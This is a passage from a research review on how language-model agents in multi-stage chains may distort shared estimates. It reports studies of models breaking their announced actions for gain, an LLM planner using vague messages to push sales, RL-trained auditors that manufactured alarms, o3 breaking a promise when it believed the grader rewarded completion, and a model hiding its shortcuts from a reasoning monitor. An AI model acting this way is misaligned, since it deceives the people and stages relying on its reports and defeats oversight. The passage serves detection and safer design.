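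A planner whose goal is sales regardless of quality behaves differently. The table shows changes that could benefit it when the baseline precision is 0.80. Whether each change is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much later sales count toward the planner's goal.

| Shared belief that the product is good | Chance of a sale at the baseline | Planner's change | Chance of a sale after the change |
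|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | Raise precision to 0.85 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 38% | Lower precision to 0.70 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 65% | Lower precision to just under 0.75 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 100% | None | 100% |

In the first row, buyers would ignore a message of ordinary precision, so the planner makes it more precise, hoping for good news. In the second row, a precise message would probably be bad news, so the planner makes it as vague as it can while buyers still follow it.

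In the third row, the planner starts a cascade. At the baseline precision, an unfavourable message lowers a buyer's belief from 0.75 to 0.43, and the buyer declines. At a precision of 0.74, the same message lowers it only to 0.51, and the buyer still buys. As in any cascade, the next buyer learns nothing from the purchase, so the planner can repeat this indefinitely. If opinion is very unfavourable, the planner instead leaves the precision at the baseline.

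Arghal and colleagues then gave the planner's role to a language model, EXAONE Deep 32B, in a simulation about buying a car, where language models also played the buyers and wrote the messages. For most levels of belief, the planner's choices were within 10 percent of the theoretical optimum. When its goal was sales, it spent heavily to escape an unfavourable opinion, lowered the precision when opinion was near the middle and stopped spending once opinion was favourable. It also avoided extreme precisions and reduced its spending gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff. The researchers interpret the gradual change as an adaptation to buyers who overreact to surprising messages, but a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers could also have contributed.

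When the car was bad and the planner wanted sales, the buyers' total welfare fell by 40 to 50 percent. The simulated buyers could do little to protect themselves, because their prompt mentioned neither the planner's goal nor the precision of the messages. But welfare fell by a similar amount in the calculation with ideal buyers, who knew how precise the messages were but still lacked the information that vague messages left out.

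In the launch chain, an orchestrator could have the same effect by summarizing one specialist's findings in detail and another's vaguely. It would have more freedom than the planner. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant information and can't commit to a policy in advance, so an orchestrator could read the findings before deciding which to describe vaguely.

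### Announcements in repeated games

Whereas the planner was instructed to seek sales, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, told models only to maximize their own payoff and let them decide whether to mislead. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately stated its plan, announced an action to the others, received all the announcements and then acted, with no obligation to do what it had announced.

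In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each gains 3. If all order the expensive dish, each gains 2. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each. Each diner therefore has a reason to promise to order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements when all five used the same model.

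| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Visiting a bar that may be crowded | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteering so that others benefit | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Paying into a shared fund | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| A project limited by the least effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

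The share of announcements each model broke varied by more than 60 percentage points between games, so a developer can't learn from one task how honest a model will be in another. Claude broke none in one game and at most 62 percent in any other, while Llama broke at least 10 percent in every game and nearly all of them in two. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, but no single model covered that whole range.

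A model that breaks its announcement is not always lying for selfish gain. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. All five Llama agents ordered the cheap dish, and each gained almost 3.

An agent may also depart from its announcement because it changed its mind after hearing the others. The private plans help to distinguish this from an intention to mislead. GPT-5.2 had planned almost all of its departures in the restaurant game, but only 4.5 percent of them in the volunteering game. The plans are imperfect evidence of intention because each agent saw its plan again before announcing and acting, which may have encouraged it to follow through.

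Some models became more honest as they saw one another's records. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and 6 percent in the second. But their average payoff stayed at about 2, because they kept ordering the expensive dish and now usually announced it. Models that each take one turn in a fixed sequence don't get this feedback unless the developer shows them how accurate earlier reports were.

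### Whether later models discount a biased source

A biased report does less harm if its readers allow for the bias. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) calls this ability vigilance, which means letting a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives determine how far to change one's mind. People have some vigilance, since they find research less credible when they learn it had private funding (*Under the Influence*, 2026). But *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, and others in which they trusted messages too little.

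How much a forecaster should discount an analyst's report depends on whether the report is favorable. Suppose an analyst has a signal that is right two times in three. It always reports a good signal as "likely", but it also reports a bad signal as "likely" half the time. A report of "likely" should then multiply the odds of success by 1.25, instead of by 2 as it would if the analyst were honest. A report of "unlikely" should still halve the odds, because the analyst never gives that answer after a good signal. A forecaster that discounted both reports would give too little weight to "unlikely", which is the more reliable one.

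In the repeated games, Llama often failed to discount what other models said. In the restaurant game, one Llama agent among four GPT agents gained 0.82 per round while the others gained 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it gained 0.02 and they gained 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap dish when the others promised to do the same, but they then ordered the expensive dish. After every round, Llama saw who had broken a promise, and it scored each player's trustworthiness, yet the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

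However, when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents gained 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents. The same model was therefore not always the victim, and Llama's behaviour depended on the group as well as the game.

Poker tests a similar skill, because a player has to judge what a bet reveals about an opponent who may be bluffing. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,084 estimates of an opponent's hand. The estimates were slightly closer to calculations based on the cards alone than to calculations that also used the opponent's actions. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17 percent, compared with 66 percent in the reference calculation.

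After the opponent acted, the model changed its estimates by three to six times too much, and the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. A forecaster that updated like this would react about as strongly to a weak hint as to decisive evidence. It could not reliably give a biased report somewhat less weight.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a different error in the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. In repeated games, the model's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first but too little later. The poker study used the model's stated beliefs instead. This may explain part of the difference, since internal beliefs were closer to the ideal than stated ones in early rounds. Llama 3.1 70B is an old model, so neither result shows how well current models judge a source.

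### A formula for stubborn neighbours

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, asked whether a simple formula from sociology could describe how groups of language models change their beliefs. It gives an agent's belief in the next round as

γ × s + (1 − γ) × α × b + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × m

Here s is the agent's original belief, b is its current belief, and m is the average belief of the agents it hears from, weighted by its trust in each. The parameter γ is the agent's attachment to its original belief, and α is its resistance to changing its current belief.

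Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.40, with γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5, and hears only from an analyst that always says 0.90. The forecaster moves to 0.60, then 0.68, then 0.71, and settles at 0.73. If γ were 0, it would settle at 0.90. An ideal reader would learn nothing from hearing the same unsupported figure again, but in this formula each repetition moves the forecaster closer to it.

Across six language models, the formula accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in beliefs over ten rounds. It also predicted beliefs in the last three rounds well from the earlier ones. These tests were fairly favourable to the formula, because beliefs tend to settle within ten rounds and the prompts gave agents traits it already includes, such as stubbornness.

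Abedini and colleagues then gave one agent in a group of six a false answer as its own belief and told it to defend that answer. The share of honest agents that moved from a right answer to a wrong one was 65 percent when the misleader was at the center and all communication went through it, 33 percent when all agents could communicate with each other, and 24 percent when the misleader was at the edge of the network. An orchestrator is at the center, so a developer should check it for bias before the specialists.

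The honest agents did discount a source when told how far to trust it. Abedini and colleagues tested agents on questions with known answers, attached a trust score to each agent's messages and told the agents reading them to rely on those scores. With GPT-5 mini, the share of agents misled fell from 19 to 2 percent. But when the misleading agent had an undeserved high score, the share rose to 83 percent. Continuing to check answers and update the scores brought it down to 35 percent.

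The readers relied on a label and did not work out the source's motives. A trust score based on test questions measures how accurate a model is when it has nothing to gain. An analyst model could score well on them and still exaggerate the chances of a launch it has a stake in.

### When nobody gives the instruction

These experiments differed in how much the models decided for themselves. The misleading traders were told to oppose the truth, and the stubborn agent was given a false answer to defend. The planner was given only a goal and a payoff formula, and worked out on its own that vague messages would help. The players in the repeated games chose whether to mislead, but they too were told to maximize explicit payoffs. None of the results show how often a model with ordinary instructions would distort a handoff.

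Instructed deception is more useful as a stress test. If a chain fails when its analyst is told to mislead, it would also fail if the analyst sent the same handoffs for any other reason, because later stages respond to what they read. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the misleading traders opposed the truth on every question and so ran down their money. A model that distorted only when it had something to gain could bet honestly on 49 questions and use its winnings to move the price on the one it cared about.

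An instructed model may also be easier to detect. The agents in the repeated games often wrote down their intention to mislead, but the prompt had asked them to plan both an announcement and an action. A monitor that looks for such plans could do well in this experiment but miss a model that exaggerates without writing down why.

A developer can approach the uninstructed case by removing the instruction in steps. The analyst in the launch chain could first be told to mislead the forecaster, then given only the goal of getting the launch approved, then told only that its team would benefit, and finally given none of these. Each version would use the same evidence and a neutral first estimate, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If the distortion stops when the developer removes the goal from the prompt, they can concentrate on who writes the prompts. If the analyst still exaggerates in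 the last version by more than chance would explain, the cause must be something else, such as the model's training or the chain's selection rules.

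## Evidence from training and from deployed systems

Reinforcement learning could lead an analyst model to exaggerate even if no prompt gives it a reason to, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern in a model's thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected. If analysts that overstate their estimates receive more reward, overstatement will become more common, even if no analyst reasons about the forecaster or knows why overstating is rewarded.

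Selection can continue after training. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a customer gives the next job to the model instance that completed the last one. Likewise, a developer selects for acceptance by trying several versions of the analyst and keeping the one whose reports the forecaster accepts most often.

### Three ways to reward a stage

A developer who trains the analyst could reward the accuracy of its own report, the accuracy of the final estimate, or the use that later stages make of its work. Suppose the analyst's private belief is 0.70. The forecaster has no evidence of its own, starts from 0.50 and moves halfway towards whatever the analyst reports. A report of r then leads to a final estimate of

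(0.50 + r) ÷ 2

The developer could measure use in at least two ways, rewarding the analyst either when the final estimate is close to its report or when its report moves the final estimate far from 0.50.

| What the developer rewards | Analyst's best report | Final estimate | Expected Brier score of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the analyst's report | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy of the final estimate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
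| Use, measured by closeness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Use, measured by movement | 0 or 1 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.41 or 0.21 |

If the analyst reports only once and is rewarded for its own accuracy, it does best by reporting honestly. But this reward gives it no reason to pass on anything except the number. It could report 0.70 and leave out a rival's price cut that the forecaster needed to know about.

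Rewarding every stage according to the final score removes the gain from making others wrong, as shown in the theory of repeated reports, but a stage may still have reason to misreport to the next one. Here the analyst does best by reporting 0.90, because the forecaster reacts too little to its reports. This is a strategic distortion, although it improves the final estimate. It becomes harmful if the manager reads the analyst's report directly, or if the developer installs a new forecaster that takes reports at face value. The final estimate would then be 0.90, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A developer can reduce the distortion by also scoring the analyst's own report. If the two scores count equally, the analyst's best report falls to 0.74. Training the forecaster to weigh reports correctly would remove the reason for the distortion.

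Rewarding an analyst for how much the forecaster uses its report is the most dangerous option, because the report that maximizes the reward no longer depends on what the analyst believes. An analyst rewarded when the forecaster's final estimate is close to its report does best by repeating the forecaster's existing view, and one rewarded for moving the estimate does best by reporting an extreme value. Developers may still be tempted by these rewards because they can measure use immediately but may wait a year to learn whether the launch succeeded.

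### Working out which stage helped

It is hard to tell from a shared final score which stage improved the estimate. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, measured where the improvement came from within a single search agent, which reinforcement learning had improved by up to 32 percentage points. The method divides the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries and extracting the final answer. The trained model and its untrained version then answer questions together, with the roles divided between them in all 16 possible ways.

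Selvendran divides the improvement using Shapley values, which average each role's contribution over every order in which the trained versions could replace the untrained ones. Suppose a trained analyst alone raises a launch chain's accuracy by 2 points, a trained forecaster alone raises it by 4, and both together raise it by 12. The analyst adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 5. The forecaster's share is 7. The interaction between them is 6 points, which is the improvement beyond the sum of their separate gains.

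Query writing accounted for no more than 15 percent of the gain in the search agents. Answer extraction contributed more of the gain in larger models, while smaller base models relied on a combination of reasoning and deciding when to search. One agent performed all four roles, and Selvendran measured their contributions after training, so the results don't show how separate models behave when they share a reward.

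The same swaps could still be useful in a chain. An analyst that exaggerates and a forecaster that underreacts would do well together and badly with other partners, which would produce a large interaction. Two honest models that had learned a convenient format for their handoffs would also produce one, so a developer who finds a large interaction should compare the reports with the evidence before suspecting distortion.

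### Auditors that learned to raise alarms

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models for hidden or worrying behaviour. Their study comes close to showing how a reward can distort an assessment without any instruction to mislead.

They first tried two simple rewards. One increased with how concerning an investigation's results appeared. The other was all or nothing, and used target models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour for the auditor to find. Under these rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Some pressured the target to confess.

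Rosu and Wang then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. The reward from this comparison was harder to exploit, but they also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. When half of the training used such targets, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

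The judge resembles a later stage in a chain because it read the auditor's work and its verdict determined the reward, but it didn't revise an estimate and pass it on. Rosu and Wang's summary also gives no separate measure of what the auditor believed, so a false alarm could have been an honest mistake that training encouraged. In the launch chain, the researcher's training should include unremarkable products, because if every training case rewards a striking discovery, the researcher will learn to report one.

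### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, which is more general than a habit of raising alarms. This reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards proper work, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one whose goal is to do the task properly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. In one experiment, one copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Neither received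 the grader's preference in the prompt, where a capable model might have recognized it as a test.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
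|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 percent rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. The results showed that it would largely stop if it believed the grader valued honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on 14 coding evaluations in which the conflict was over style, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

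Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to its initial training on text and later training on example answers, rather than to reinforcement learning. They caution against generalizing this finding to other model families.

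The o3 experiments involved one model and one grader, with no later model and no shared estimate. In a chain, the effect of reward-seeking would depend on what the model believes is being rewarded. An analyst has a reason to be accurate if it believes its grader checks reports against outcomes, but if it believes the grader is the forecaster, which accepts or rejects its work, it has a reason to write whatever the forecaster will accept.

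A developer could test this by adapting the method. Training documents would teach one copy of the analyst that graders reward reports adopted by later stages, and another copy that graders reward reports that prove accurate. Both copies would then assess the same air purifier from the same evidence. A consistent difference between their reports would show that beliefs about reward affect the shared estimate, even when the prompt contains nothing about reward.

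### Why some traits spread

Researchers have begun to measure how training makes a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average = selection + transmission

The selection term is the covariance between the trait and the relative weight that training gives each attempt. If half of an analyst's attempts exaggerate, and training weights those attempts at 1.1 and the honest ones at 0.9, selection raises the share that exaggerate from 50 to 55 percent. The transmission term covers any change in the trait as it passes from one round to the next.

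In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked three of its internal features. They held each feature's scores fixed so that only selection could change their average. Whether a feature became more or less common depended on whether it was initially associated with high or low reward, though the size and path of the change varied.

A trait can covary with reward for different reasons. Suppose an analyst writes confidently mainly when its evidence is good. Rewarding accuracy could then make confident wording more common, even in reports based on weak evidence. The forecaster would trust those reports too much, but the analyst would not have learned the confident wording because of its effect on the forecaster. Growing exaggeration during training is therefore evidence of strategic distortion only if the reward came from the exaggeration's effect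 on later stages.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could dominate even if very rare at first, as long as training was varied enough.

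Variety in training tasks could matter because it gives a general habit more chances to earn reward than a narrow trick. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn reward, while a habit of working out what the grader wants has 10,000. By the same reasoning, a model that developers train in many different chains, and reward when its output is used, might learn to work out what the next reader will accept. This is a prediction, since neither the framework nor the toy model deals with a shared estimate.

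A trait would also have to carry over from training to the chain where the model works. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) describe an economic model in which training on some cases changes an agent's bias, which then affects its behavior in cases left out of training. The bias moves only part of the way, so the best training usually overcorrects. As a simplified example, suppose an analyst overstates by 0.10, and training moves its bias halfway to the level it is taught. Training it to report accurately would leave a bias of 0.05 on new products, while training it to understate by 0.10 would remove that bias but make its reports too low on the products used in training. Gao and Wolitzky find that overcorrecting loses this advantage if the bias could take any form, because training on some cases then offers no reliable benefit in others.

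### When a reward reaches the reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses a Google training run to illustrate why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes there. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The model left 36.4 percent of its shortcuts unmentioned, up from 11.2 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which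 suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

The 61 percent fall was in the use of suspicious words, not in the number of shortcuts the model discussed, so someone who counted those words would have thought the problem was shrinking quickly. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

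A similar pressure could arise in a chain without an accident. Suppose the analyst's notes include the sentence "I could not confirm the order figure, so 0.65 is partly a guess." The forecaster rightly gives the estimate less weight. If the developer rewards the analyst when the forecaster relies on its estimate, attempts that leave out the sentence will get more reward, and training will gradually remove such admissions. The forecaster then loses a useful warning, and anyone who later checks the notes has less evidence of what the analyst believed.

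The safer design separates working notes from the handoff. The developer stores the notes but hides them from later stages and graders, so the reward never depends on their wording. The handoff contains the estimate, the evidence and a statement of what the analyst couldn't confirm. This separation is imperfect because the same model writes both, and training it to write persuasive handoffs could change its notes too. It also conflicts with default settings that pass the whole conversation to the next model.

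### What records of failures contain

Measuring how often models act on a motive requires records of ordinary work, because experiments can only show that the motive is possible. The largest collection discussed here, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,642 traces, or step-by-step records, from seven open-source systems in which several models worked together. The systems failed between 41 and 86.7 percent of the time.

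Six experts read about 150 traces closely, and the researchers used their observations to define 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the larger collection. It agreed with the experts on 94 percent of labels but found only 77 percent of the failures they marked.

Two of the categories, withholding information and a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its actions, look relevant to distortion. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists them as 0.8 and 13.2 percent of all failures, respectively. It presents its figures as results from its own agents, but other figures in the same list exactly match those of Cemri and colleagues, so the figures probably come from the original study.

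The labels describe what happened but not why. In Cemri and colleagues' example of withholding, a model with access to a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username should take. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. The phone model gained nothing by withholding this. Similarly, a model whose actions contradict its reasoning may be confused, careless or deceptive. The low figure for withholding is also weak evidence that models share what they know, because a labeller can notice missing information only if it appears elsewhere in the trace.

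Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe these failure rates as "in production", but the traces come from benchmark tasks in coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a newer classification that allows several causes for one failure, but notes that it still needs testing on deployed systems. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have also deployed their five designs as live agents that forecast future events. Those forecasts can later be compared with outcomes, which makes them closer to the launch chain than a coding benchmark is.

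METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents read one another's messages and built on them. None of these records shows a model distorting a shared estimate for strategic reasons without a prompt that gave it the motive. Most of them could not show this, because they were not designed to record a model's private belief.

### What a log would have to record

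Developers can't distinguish inherited error, honest herding and strategic distortion using a log that contains only the handoffs and the final answer. They would have to collect more data while the chain runs.

| What the developer records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every source and tool result that a stage read | Whether the stage had good evidence or inherited an error |
| An estimate before the stage reads earlier answers | How far the earlier answers moved it |
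| An estimate after reading, which no later stage will use | Its private belief, for comparison with its report |
| The exact handoff, and what the next stage received | Whether the model or the software left something out |
| The instructions, selection rules and training rewards | What the stage could gain |
| The eventual outcome | Whether reports lean in one direction over many cases |

To get the unused estimate, the software can copy the analyst's conversation just before the handoff and ask the copy for a probability that won't be passed on. Strategic distortion should make this probability differ from the reported one, but honest herding should not.

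A single gap is weak evidence, since Zhou and colleagues' agents changed their answers by 0.185 on average when simply asked again. If those changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.23. A developer would then need about 170 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average exaggeration of 0.05 at the usual significance threshold, and more than 1,000 for an exaggeration of 0.02. If the analyst exaggerates only when its report could change the decision, averaging over all cases will hide much of the effect, so the developer should examine those cases separately.

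The unused estimate may also be unreliable. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought evaluators wanted. An analyst that had learned to exaggerate might give the same inflated figure in the copied conversation, and the log would then show no gap between the two estimates.

The developer could also compare versions of the analyst, which avoids relying on its answer to a special question. The developer could train two copies from the same starting point, rewarding one for its own accuracy and the other for use by the forecaster, and then give both the same evidence. If only the copy trained for use exaggerates, and it exaggerates less when it learns that no other model will read its report, that would be strong evidence that training created the motive to exaggerate.
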